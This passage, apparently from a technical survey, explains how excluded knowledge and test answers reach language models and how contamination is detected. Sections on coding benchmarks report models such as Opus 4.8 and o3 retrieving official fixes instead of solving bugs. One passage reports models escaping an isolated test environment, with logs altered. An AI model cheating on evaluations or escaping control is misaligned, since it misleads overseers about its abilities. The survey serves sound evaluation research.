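surprisal = −log₂(probability of the text) / (length of the text in bytes)

A model should assign higher surprisal, meaning lower probability, to descriptions of events after its cutoff. On nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*, talkie's surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Measuring surprisal can detect information that a model has learned but fails to give in an answer, though it is poor at detecting small leaks.

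Liu measured the Chinese model's bits per character on a history of the Qing dynasty compiled after 1840, and divided each result by a modern model's. The ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. But it climbed gradually from a low in the 1770s instead of jumping at 1840, and the court records that dominate the training data for this dynasty stop in 1820. In smaller models, adding the later court records reduced the increase from 33% to 16%, and the results with and without them diverged from the 1820s onward. The test therefore detects whether a model was trained on a large body of text about a period, but it did not detect the late books and notes that Liu had found by searching.

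### False biology documents that raised test scores

In their experiment with false biology papers, O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen an exclusion with synthetic data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers in two ways. The milder version replaced advanced terms, names and numbers with plausible errors. The stronger one changed the text radically and added many references to high-school cell biology. The researchers mixed these documents into the last stage of pretraining.

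The false documents seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the real subject from later fine-tuning, as measured by multiple-choice questions. In the other tests, they gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised scores on the excluded subject. The researchers were surprised because Anthropic had earlier reported success with a similar approach.

The researchers suspect that the biology vocabulary helped the models exploit clues in the questions. If so, the models got better at the test without learning the facts. The models didn't pick up false beliefs from the documents because Claude had rewritten each paper separately, which made the errors inconsistent across papers. For example, one paper might give a protein one wrong function while the next gave it another.

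Some true content may also have survived the rewriting. For the milder version, Claude was instructed to preserve common knowledge and change only material at college level or above, and it may have missed some of that material. O'Brien and colleagues note that false documents cannot teach correct facts "if done correctly", and that condition allows for this explanation.

General practice with multiple-choice questions probably matters less. The researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 documents of such questions, excluding any that their biology keyword list flagged, and each model gained only about 2 points on the biology test. A more useful comparison would be to train a filtered model on harmless text with the same vocabulary as the false documents. If its score rose as much, the vocabulary would be the likely cause.

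### Relying on other developers' models

In November 2026 Reuters reported on Chinese laboratories that train their models on the outputs of American ones. A developer that does this may carefully filter its own web data and still bring the excluded knowledge back through the outputs of the teacher model. It usually can't check what the teacher model was trained on, because few companies publish their training data. The teacher model's developer may also have excluded different things, such as weapons knowledge but not the questions in a particular test.

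The problem should be smaller for dangerous knowledge than for test questions. Many teacher models refuse to write about weapons, but they would not normally refuse to write a programming exercise that happens to match a benchmark. Leaving a subject out of the prompts also helps, but the distillation experiments showed that a teacher can pass on signals that no reader would notice.

Training on text written by other models also makes models less independent of one another. *Introducing talkie* points out that nearly all modern models are trained on web data, either directly or through distillation and synthetic data. If models from two companies give the same answer, they may have learned it from the same source. If a developer uses one to check the other's training data for leaks, both may have the same gaps.

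A developer can use its own filtered model as the teacher instead of an outside one. That model can't pass on a fact it never learned unless it can infer it, but it may be a weaker teacher. In a comparison on 376 prompts, the better version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, a historical model trained on answers that modern models had written freely. TypewriterLM is more than twice as large, so the restrictions may have weakened it more than this small disadvantage suggests.

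If a developer has to use an outside teacher, it can filter the teacher's output. The word check by Luo and colleagues is unusually strict, and a program can apply it without judging what an answer means. The check works when answers should stay close to a known passage, but it would rule out most of the explanations and new exercises that developers want from synthetic data. Developers need a classifier to filter those, one that recognises the excluded content in any wording, and such classifiers make mistakes.

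Developers can store the name of the teacher model, the prompt and any source passage with each generated text, which helps when the filter fails. If a source later turns out to contain test questions, the developer can find and remove every text generated from it. But a teacher model can also add something from memory, as the commercial system did with the HumanEval solution, and the record would then point to the wrong source. The record is also easily lost when someone posts the text online and another developer collects it.

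Even a complete record can be misleading if it copies a bad label. The filter let through the volume that mentioned Czechoslovakia because its catalogue entry gave the correct starting date for the series.

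## Search, retrieval and memory at the time of use

Even if a developer kept every mislabelled book and generated exercise out of the training data, the same material might still reach the model while it is answering a question. A user can paste it in, a search tool can fetch it, or the software can load it from notes on an earlier conversation. In each case the text enters the model's context without changing its weights.

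### How a model uses text it never trained on

Suppose a user pastes in an atlas page that names Dorvash as the capital of Quellin, then asks for the capital. The model computes a hidden state for every token of the page and the question. In a typical model, each layer includes a step called attention, which moves information between tokens. The layer turns each hidden state into three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The last token of the question then receives

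Σ_j a_j · v_j, where a_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q · k_i / √d)

Here q is the last token's query, the sums run over all the tokens so far, and d is the number of entries in q. The better a token's key matches the query, the more its value contributes. Training gave the model weights that make a question about a capital match a passage that names one, whatever the country, so information from "Dorvash" reaches the point where the model predicts its answer. Once the software clears the context, the model can no longer answer the question.

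Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that because of this ability, removing knowledge from the weights cannot by itself control what a system outputs. Their example is a model that knows what cats, tigers and zebras are. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. A user can still write that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "big" or "striped" as well, and the model would then lose zebras. The researchers write the result as

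M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

where M is the original model, M′ is the model after unlearning and X stands for questions on the removed subject. With the right prompt, the second model answers about as well as the first.

A better unlearning method would not help, because even a model retrained without the forget set can understand the definition. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter the system's inputs and outputs. They expect such filters to be imperfect, since whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. A refusal can also help a malicious user by showing which chemical recipes are dangerous. Their argument is about controlling content and does not cover requests to delete personal data.

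*UnUnlearning* supports this with examples rather than an experiment, and its argument is weaker the more the user has to supply. A user can define a tiger in a few words. For an arbitrary fact such as Quellin's capital, the user would have to supply the fact itself, and would gain nothing from hearing it repeated. A system with a search tool, however, can find the missing text for a user who doesn't have it.

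### Filtered models with the source in front of them

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did well on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological threats when the source abstracts were in their context, as did the unfiltered model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions. Experts were meant to know each answer without the abstract, while non-experts were meant to find the question hard without it and trivial with it. The models took the test both "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract as well.

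Models with circuit breaking failed to use the answer even when it was in their context. Filtering affects only what a model learns, whereas circuit breaking disrupts its processing of any text on the subject, including text it is given at the time of use. O'Brien and colleagues trained extra weights at six layers to make the hidden states for such text perpendicular to the original ones, with the aim of leaving later layers little usable information. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also helped against prompts that included 16 solved questions. But no defence they tested, alone or in combination, withstood an attacker who could both fine-tune the model and give it the source text.

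The researchers add that a person with the same search tool could use it directly, so the model may provide little extra help. This is fair for their open-book test, in which a non-expert could have read the answer in the abstract. But the model could help more if the hard part is finding the right twenty papers, noticing where they disagree and explaining them to a beginner, none of which the test measured.

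A filtered model can use information it is given even if that information was excluded from its training, which can also help a company that keeps the model's weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting such a model to a database of dual-use biology only when a trusted user is logged in. The company could then serve a vetted laboratory and the general public with the same model, without training a second one.

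### Test answers on the web

Search-time contamination happens when a model finds test material online while it is being tested. It mostly affects deep research agents, which search the web, open pages and reason about them over many turns before answering. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (June 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues divided the contamination into three types and built a detector for each.

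| Type | What the agent finds | How the researchers detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result whose address contains the test's name or belongs to a site that hosts tests | Matching addresses against a list of patterns |
| Question context | The question's wording or source passage, without the answer | Measuring the longest run of text that the page shares with the question |
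| Explicit answer | The question together with its answer | Having a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read the page |

On a test where people had labelled the leaked answers, the third detector found 83% of them and raised no false alarms.

The researchers ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-source agent, on six sets of medical questions. It found explicit answers to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams and appear on many revision sites. On the other five sets, the share was between 1% and 8%. Finding a leaked answer usually had an immediate effect. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was correct 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% just after. These figures somewhat exaggerate the jump because turns with no provisional answer counted as wrong. Metadata and question context did not consistently help.

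Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated a search agent's scores by up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. This figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions, 24.8%, and its score on those where its searches turned up no metadata, 20.8%. But the agent found explicit answers to only three questions, which could account for at most 2 points of the gap. The two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty.

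MedMCQA allows a better estimate, because the agent found leaked answers to 507 questions there. It got 95% of those questions right, compared with 84% of the questions where it found only metadata. If it would otherwise have done equally well on both groups, the leaks added about 2.5 points to its score.

An agent can find leaked answers often and still gain little from them. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial Google agent, opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam. Yet it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks could add little to its score.

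The term comes from a 2025 study by Han and colleagues at Scale AI, which makes training data and tests for AI developers. According to Wang and colleagues, that study looked for visits to Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. This method misses answers on forums and revision sites, and it counts visits that reveal no answer. In the newer study, agents scored higher on questions with metadata leaks than on other questions in four tests, but lower in two. One possible reason for the lower scores is that agents search longer on hard questions, which gives them more chances to come across the test.

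Leaks also led Anthropic to correct published results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's *System Card* (2026) includes scores on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require searching the web. In March 2026, an improved check found that the model had reached some correct answers through leaked material instead of the intended research. The check flagged 11 answers from a version in which several copies of the model worked together. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the system still got 8 right. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, whereas counting all 11 as wrong would have lowered it by almost 0.9 points. A model's use of a leaked answer is therefore poor evidence that it could not have found the answer through the intended research.

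### Searches limited to the past

To avoid waiting years for results, researchers often test a model's forecasting on events that have already happened and let it search only for pages from before the question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked whether these date limits work. They took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and retrieved about 100 pages for each through Google's date filter. A third of the pages contained later information. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and for 55% when the search used DuckDuckGo.

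Some pages had changed since their original date. A 2017 page about missile launches, for instance, listed launches up to 2023. Other pages showed newer material around an old article, such as a link to news of a December 2023 launch beside an article from 2016. Some pages gave the wrong date for their last update. The answer to a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024 could also be inferred from a timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

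To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. They tested an open-weight model from OpenAI on 93 questions from 2025, after its training data ended. It scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information and 0.108 with pages that leaked a lot. So for this model, pages without leaks were almost no help. The leaking condition was extreme, however. The researchers had picked questions with at least one page that gave away the answer, and they showed the model only the leaking pages, about five per question. An ordinary search would mix these with dozens of harmless ones, which might weaken the effect.

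Search results can reveal information about later events even when every page is old. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. They suspect that today's search engines rank old pages partly by what later became important. A filter that checks each page for later information cannot catch this, because the clue is in which pages appear and in what order.

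### Fixes in a program's later history

Coding benchmarks often use real bugs that someone has since fixed. SWE-bench and its successors give an agent an old version of an open-source program and a description of the bug, then check the repair with hidden tests. The program comes in a repository that records its changes. If the benchmark's makers forget to delete the changes made after the bug report, the official fix remains in the agent's working folder. The fix is usually on the web as well.

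Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found later history in the public version of SWE-bench Pro and estimated that it raised scores by up to 6.9%. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes another test from which later history had been removed for programs written in Python but not for those in other languages. After the researchers removed the rest, none of eight models scored higher than before, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points.

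The largest effects come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how the company had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful ones, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. It found fixes on the web far more often than in the repository's history. Cursor then blocked access to the history and nearly all of the internet, and ran the tests again.

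| Test | Model | Open | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's open score on SWE-bench Pro, but sealing lowered that score by only 14 points. As with BrowseComp, the model could apparently solve most of those problems without the leak. Some of the 14-point drop may also come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

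Newer models seem more likely to look for the fix. Jain reports a drop of less than 1 point on both tests for Opus 4.6, far less than for Opus 4.8 in the same setup. OpenAI's models generally had smaller drops, so the pattern is not universal. For an older review, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the logs of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in late 2025. Among 498 coding tasks, they found only two that a model, OpenAI's o3, had solved by reading a newer version of the code. The two reviews are hard to compare directly because Hamin and Edelman call their figures lower bounds and Jain notes that the amount of cheating depends on the prompt.

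### What survives a deleted conversation

Many assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next. The software saves a summary of what the user said, later picks the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the context. Excluded information can also return this way, because deleting a conversation may not delete what the system derived from it.

Suppose Ana tells an assistant that she has diabetes and asks it to plan her meals. The system stores the conversation, writes a note that says "has diabetes, cooks for two" and puts a clinic appointment in her calendar. Ana then deletes the conversation. If the software removes only the transcript, the assistant will learn of the diagnosis from the note the next time she asks for a recipe. If it also removes every note that mentions diabetes, the assistant may still see that she avoids sugar and visits an endocrinologist every three months.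 A capable model can guess the diagnosis from those two facts, just as a model can deduce a family relationship that a developer has removed from its weights.

Summaries make deletion harder because they mix sources. On long tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 can replace its earlier context with a summary and continue. Anthropic used this feature in its BrowseComp runs, in which the model could use up to 10 million tokens. Removing one document from a summary of twenty requires rewriting the summary from the other nineteen, if the system still has them.

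The remedy is for each note to list the conversations and files it came from, much like the records developers can keep for synthetic data. Deleting a source would then also delete or rewrite every note that depends on it. The list has to cover notes made from other notes, and copies the assistant has sent to other programs, such as Ana's calendar. Stored notes are still much easier to clean than weights, because they are ordinary text that people can read, search and erase. That advantage disappears if the company has already trained a model on the conversation.

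### Blocklists, frozen collections and logs

A blocklist stops a search tool from opening certain addresses. Anthropic used one when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam with web access. The list covers all of Hugging Face, several sites where students share coursework, and individual items such as a post on X. It has three entries for the paper that introduced the test, one for each form of its address. A blocklist works well against known copies of a test, but it misses copies at unlisted addresses, and blocking a whole site also blocks its harmless pages. It would work much less well for a dangerous subject, because the facts may be spread over thousands of ordinary scientific pages.

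*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines several barriers against leaks. A blocklist excludes sites that publish the outcomes, the search engine filters by date, a language model discards pages that contain later information, and data tools return nothing from after the cutoff. These barriers catch different leaks, but none corrects a search ranking shaped by later events.

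A frozen collection is a fixed set of documents, saved before a chosen date, that replaces the live web. It keeps out later edits and new sidebars, but it cannot help if the answer was already in the collection. Wang and colleagues saw this with Valyu, a commercial agent that seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. Valyu found no leaked answers to 100 medical exam questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on a test whose questions come from PubMed articles. Ranking can also remain a problem, as in a forecasting system described by El Lahib and colleagues that opens only saved pages but still uses live Google results to order them. Paleka and colleagues suggest using older ranking models or simple word matching instead, though these may find worse pages.

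The equivalent in coding tests is to remove the repository's later history and close the network. Agents still need to install other software, so Cursor left access to a short list of package sites. Such exceptions need care, because CAISI saw o3 install a newer release of the program it was meant to repair and read the fixed code there. Open network access is a large part of the problem. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), four of five agent setups fetched the original source code when they had internet access. But *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) cites a finding that agents keep looking for answers after losing network access, though less when the prompt names the forbidden sources.

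Access logs record the searches an agent made, the pages it opened and the commands it ran. They don't keep excluded knowledge out, but a tester can use them to find affected answers and discount them. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans commands that show a repository's history. Where it cannot disable them, it checks the log afterwards and fails any successful run that used one. This rule is simple and strict, but it may also fail a run that looked at the history and learned nothing useful.

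Other leaks take judgement to spot, and there are too many logs for people to read them all. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes having language models review logs using a list of the known cheats for each test, with examples, and a general category for anything else. Such reviewers miss some cases. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had a model review every log and people check what it flagged, but an improved version of the process later found three more leaks. Outsiders often cannot review commercial agents this way, because these agents tend to show a summary and a list of sources but not the full search.

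Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that the makers of a test cannot certify in advance that no model will look up the answers, because that depends on which model someone runs and what it can access. They therefore want each published score to come with a record of the controls used. They do not count an instruction to avoid the answers as a control, because it works only if the model obeys. They also warn against relying on logs that the model can access. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on cyberattack skills broke out of their isolated environment, and investigators found that the logs had been altered.

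## Detecting excluded material in the training data

Access logs record what an agent looked up during a test, but not what its model learned in training. To find out whether excluded text was in the training data, someone has to search the data or infer its contents from the model's behaviour. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (Dekoninck, Müller et al., 2024) sorts the methods by the access they need. Usually only the developer can search the data. Anyone can compute the probabilities an open-weight model assigns to a text, and some commercial services report these probabilities for their models. Outsiders can see only the answers from many other commercial models.

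### Searching the data itself

Suppose a test question begins, "A train that leaves Dorvash at noon reaches Meln, 120 kilometres away, at two o'clock", and then asks for the train's average speed. A web page in the training data contains the sentence, "The noon service from Dorvash covers the 120 kilometres to Meln in two hours."

The oldest kind of search looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n words. The question's first sentence has 15 words, so it contains three 13-word runs. An exact copy matches all three, but the paraphrase matches none because the longest run the two sentences share is "120 kilometres". A search for two-word runs would find the paraphrase, but it would also find every other page that mentions 120 kilometres.

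An embedding search turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. The paraphrase should score high because it describes the same journey. A notice that the noon train from Dorvash to Meln is cancelled should also score high, even though it gives neither the distance nor the journey time.

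A language model can then read the closest matches and judge which are equivalent to the question. The table uses made-up similarity scores to show how the three methods might treat four texts.

| Text in the training data | Shares a 13-word run | Similarity | Model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | 1.00 | Duplicate |
| Paraphrase | No | 0.85 | Duplicate |
| Cancellation notice | No | 0.80 | Not a duplicate |
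| Copy with "three o'clock" | Yes | 0.98 | Depends on the definition |

The last text gives a different speed but requires the same calculation. Spiesberger and colleagues would count it as a duplicate, because a model that learns to solve one problem can solve the other, but a developer worried only about memorised answers would not.

The final judgement is necessary because only 60% to 85% of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8 in their search of the Olmo 3 data were duplicates. The search also has to look beyond the closest match. Most of the CodeForces problems had a duplicate among their 100 closest matches, but the closest match itself was a duplicate for only 28.4% of them. The judging model wrongly accepted as duplicates at most 5.5% of the pairs that the researchers had labelled as different, but it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was part of the other.

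Computing the embeddings for 260 GB of text, only 1% of the pretraining data, took about two days on eight H100 chips. A developer has the resources to search more, but an outsider usually has no access to the data.

Some outsiders search the web instead. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked up 513 questions from the MMLU exam. They flagged a question if the search results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, and 13.8% of the questions met these criteria. A flag shows that a question is easy to find online, but not that any particular model trained on it.

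### Judging from the probabilities

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Training raises the probability a model assigns to the texts it was trained on, so an unusually high probability is evidence that a text was included. This evidence is weak because a model also assigns high probabilities to clichés and simple sentences that were not in its training data.

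Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, tried to improve on this by looking only at a text's most surprising tokens. Their score is

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

where the sum covers the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and E is the number of those tokens. They set k to 20. In a text of ten tokens, the score is then the average for the two least likely. If these have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.08, the score is −2.8. If they have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.02, it is −5.4. The idea is that an unseen text will usually contain a few words that take the model by surprise, such as an unexpected name, whereas training would have made those words less surprising.

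To test the score, Shi and colleagues built a dataset called WikiMIA. It contains 394 Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017, which the models had probably trained on, and 394 about events from 2023 or later, which they could not have seen. The score had an average AUC of 0.72 across five models. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen other text. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring each text by the probability of the whole text gave 0.67.

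AUC averages a detector's performance over every possible threshold, so it can hide how well the detector performs when false accusations would do serious harm. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that the detector flags only, for example, 1% of the texts that were not in the training data, then measure the share of real training texts it catches, which would also be 1% if it were guessing.

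Even a detector that clearly beats guessing on this measure may be of little use if few of the texts it checks were in the training data. Suppose a publisher checks 100,000 pages, of which 1,000 were in the training data, with a detector that catches 5% of training texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 50 pages and wrongly flags 990, so about 95% of the pages it flags were not in the training data.

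### Detectors that had learned to tell the date

WikiMIA is seriously flawed because its two groups of articles differ in age as well as in whether a model trained on them. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) demonstrates the problem with programs that never query the model. One labels an article as training data if it mentions no date in 2023 or later. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it identified 52.3% of the training texts, while the best published method identified 43.2%. A classifier that looked only at which words an article contained identified 94.7%.

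Das and colleagues did this for eight datasets, including one that pairs images with captions, and beat the best published result on every one. A detector's success on such a dataset is therefore no evidence that it can recognise training data. It may instead have picked up on the same differences between old and new text.

Narrowing the gap in dates does not fully solve the problem. In one dataset, the training texts were research papers from February 2023 and the non-training texts were papers from March. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and a major computer-vision conference had its deadline then, so the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a label from the conference's template. Still, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the blind program caught only 2.7% of the training papers, and the best published method caught only 2.5%.

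The flaw also affects a well-known finding about copyright. Shi and colleagues used Min-K% to look for 100 copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data, and in nearly 90 of them it flagged more than half of the excerpts. But they set the threshold for flagging an excerpt by comparing 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised with 50 first published in 2023. On a dataset built in much the same way, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.88 and the blind word classifier had 0.91. GPT-3 may well have been trained on the books, but the threshold could partly have separated older writing from newer.

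The best remedy is to take one collection of texts, choose at random which of them to train on, and use the rest for comparison. That is possible only for someone who trains the model or knows exactly how its data was split. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a different control, which also works when the two groups differ.<br>

In this audit of models for tabular data, the researchers repeat the test on a second model that trained on none of the texts. If the detector still separates the two groups, it must be responding to differences between the groups themselves, so only its extra accuracy on the first model is evidence that the first model trained on the texts.

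Researchers still use WikiMIA despite its flaws. *Gap-K%* (2026) introduces a newer detector and evaluates it on WikiMIA and on a second benchmark for models trained on a known collection of text called the Pile.

### The strongest attack

The detectors may have performed poorly only because they were too simple. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by scaling up the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), one of the strongest known methods. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights each.

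LiRA corrects for the fact that some texts are easier to predict than others. The attacker trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large collection, so about half of them train on any given text. The attacker measures how well the models that trained on the text typically predict it and how well the others do, then checks which group the target model's performance on that text resembles more. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for each attack.

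The first attacks targeted models trained for a single pass over the amount of data usually recommended for their size. The AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Repeating the data made detection easier. When a model with 140 million weights was trained on its data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training data, only 713 were. Its classification of a text could also change when the researchers changed the order of the training data. Even when LiRA identified a text correctly, the model could not necessarily reproduce it. For the easiest of the 713 to extract, it would take about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the model to reproduce the next 50 tokens.

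An outsider can't train 128 copies of a commercial model, so detection is likely to be harder in practice. But commercial models are far larger and may memorise more, which could make detection easier.

### Testing the order of the questions

A tester can look for signs that a model was trained on a whole test file, rather than judging one text at a time. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) does this using the order of the questions. A model trained on the file may assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. If the order carries no information, a model that wasn't trained on the file should show no such difference.

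The tester computes the model's probability for the published order and for m random orders. If b of the random orders are more probable than the published one, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 random orders beats the published order, p = (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.01. If four of them beat it, p = 0.05. For a model that never saw the file, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to come first, so the published order comes first by chance 1% of the time. A tester who reports contamination only when p is 0.01 or less will therefore wrongly flag at most 1% of clean models.

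This guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every order of the questions was equally likely when the test was made. The assumption fails if the questions are numbered or sorted by topic or difficulty, because a model might prefer that order without having seen the file. Oren and colleagues left out 14 of the 57 files in MMLU because their method flagged those files for models that should not have seen them. Test makers can guarantee exchangeability by shuffling the questions before publication.

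In the basic version, p cannot be lower than 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence requires very many random orders. Oren and colleagues therefore also use a faster version, in which they split the test set into about 50 pieces. For each piece, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across the pieces is greater than zero. The error rate of this version is only approximate, though the approximation improves with more data.

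An experiment on the method's sensitivity used a model with 1.4 billion weights, trained on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each copied into the data between 1 and 100 times. The faster version gave p-values below one in a billion for all seven sets with ten or more copies. It detected none of the three sets with a single copy, for which p was between 0.16 and 0.48. In further trials, reliable detection required around four copies. Developers routinely remove duplicates from their data, which could leave a single copy that the method would miss.

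Oren and colleagues ran 31 tests on four public models and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. They treat this result cautiously because, with 31 tests at the usual 5% threshold, one or two would be expected to look significant by chance.

The method also works only if the model was trained on the questions word for word and in their published order. If a developer shuffled the questions, or trained the model on each one separately, it would not have learned the published order.

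### When only the answers are visible

When testers can see only a model's answers, the most direct test is to give it the start of a text and see whether it can complete the rest. A long, exact completion of something unpredictable, such as a canary string, is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, while a short completion is much weaker evidence.

Reddy and Karmakar gave six models two short completion tests. In one, they hid a wrong answer to an MMLU question, told the model which answer was right and asked it to restore the missing one. The models restored the exact wording 14% of the time on average. In the other, they removed the longest word from the question, and the models restored it 47% of the time. When they also counted partial matches for the wrong answers, Reddy and Karmakar flagged 72.5% of the questions and concluded that the models had memorised most of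 them.

That conclusion goes too far. The researchers compared the results with picking words at random, but a good reader can often restore a missing word from its context, or suggest 16 when the other choices are 2, 4 and 8, without having seen the question before. The proper comparison is with new questions of the same kind, which no model could have seen. DeepSeek-R1's results are especially doubtful. It never exactly restored a missing word or a missing wrong answer, and it got only 29% of the ordinary questions right, barely more than guessing. The researchers attribute this to a distinctive kind of memorisation, but their software may have misread the model's answers.

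Another approach is to compare a model's scores on a public test with its scores on new questions. A model that does much better on the public test may have trained on it, or the new questions may be harder, as they were in the comparison by Matton and colleagues. Rewording the original questions seems to avoid this problem, since they should still require the same knowledge.

Reddy and Karmakar tried this with 100 MMLU questions. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each question, one that paraphrased it and one that referred to its main subjects indirectly, for example by what they were known for instead of by name.

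| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |

The models' average score fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on indirect references, which the researchers take as a sign that the models relied on familiar wording. But GPT-4o scored 9 points higher on the paraphrases than on the original wording. It had written the paraphrases, and may have made them clearer or used wording it handles better. With only 100 questions, chance could also explain much of the rise.

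Rewording a question evidently does more than remove familiar wording. It can make the question easier or leave out a detail that the answer depends on. An indirect reference adds a step, because the model must first identify what the question is about. A lower score after rewording may therefore have nothing to do with memory.

Song and colleagues interpret the opposite result, higher scores on damaged versions of a question, as a sign of contamination. If both a fall and a rise can count as evidence of contamination, neither is strong evidence without a control. A tester could use the same method to reword questions written after the model's training ended, and see how much the score changes when memory can't be the cause.

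### Training a model to regenerate the text

A tester can also retrain an open-weight model and watch how it changes. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) do this with a short run of reinforcement learning. They give the model the beginning of each suspected text, have it write many continuations, and reward it for overlap with the real ending. The model should learn to regenerate a text more easily if its weights already hold traces of it.

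The reward could teach the model the texts it is supposed to reveal. To limit this, Yin and colleagues also reward matches with the endings of other texts, so that the reward doesn't show which ending belongs to which beginning. The table gives the AUC for a version that also uses the text's initial probability. For the paraphrased results, another model reworded the texts before the test.

| Texts | How the two groups differ | Active reconstruction: original, paraphrased | Min-K%: original, paraphrased |
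|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | Random split | 0.705, 0.685 | 0.532, 0.511 |
| AIME, a school mathematics contest | 2021–2024 and 2025 | 0.859, 0.862 | 0.758, 0.721 |
| Book excerpts | Older and newer books | 0.784, 0.745 | 0.633, 0.610 |
| Wikipedia articles | Older and newer versions, matched to limit the effect of dates | 0.606, 0.566 | 0.454, 0.483 |
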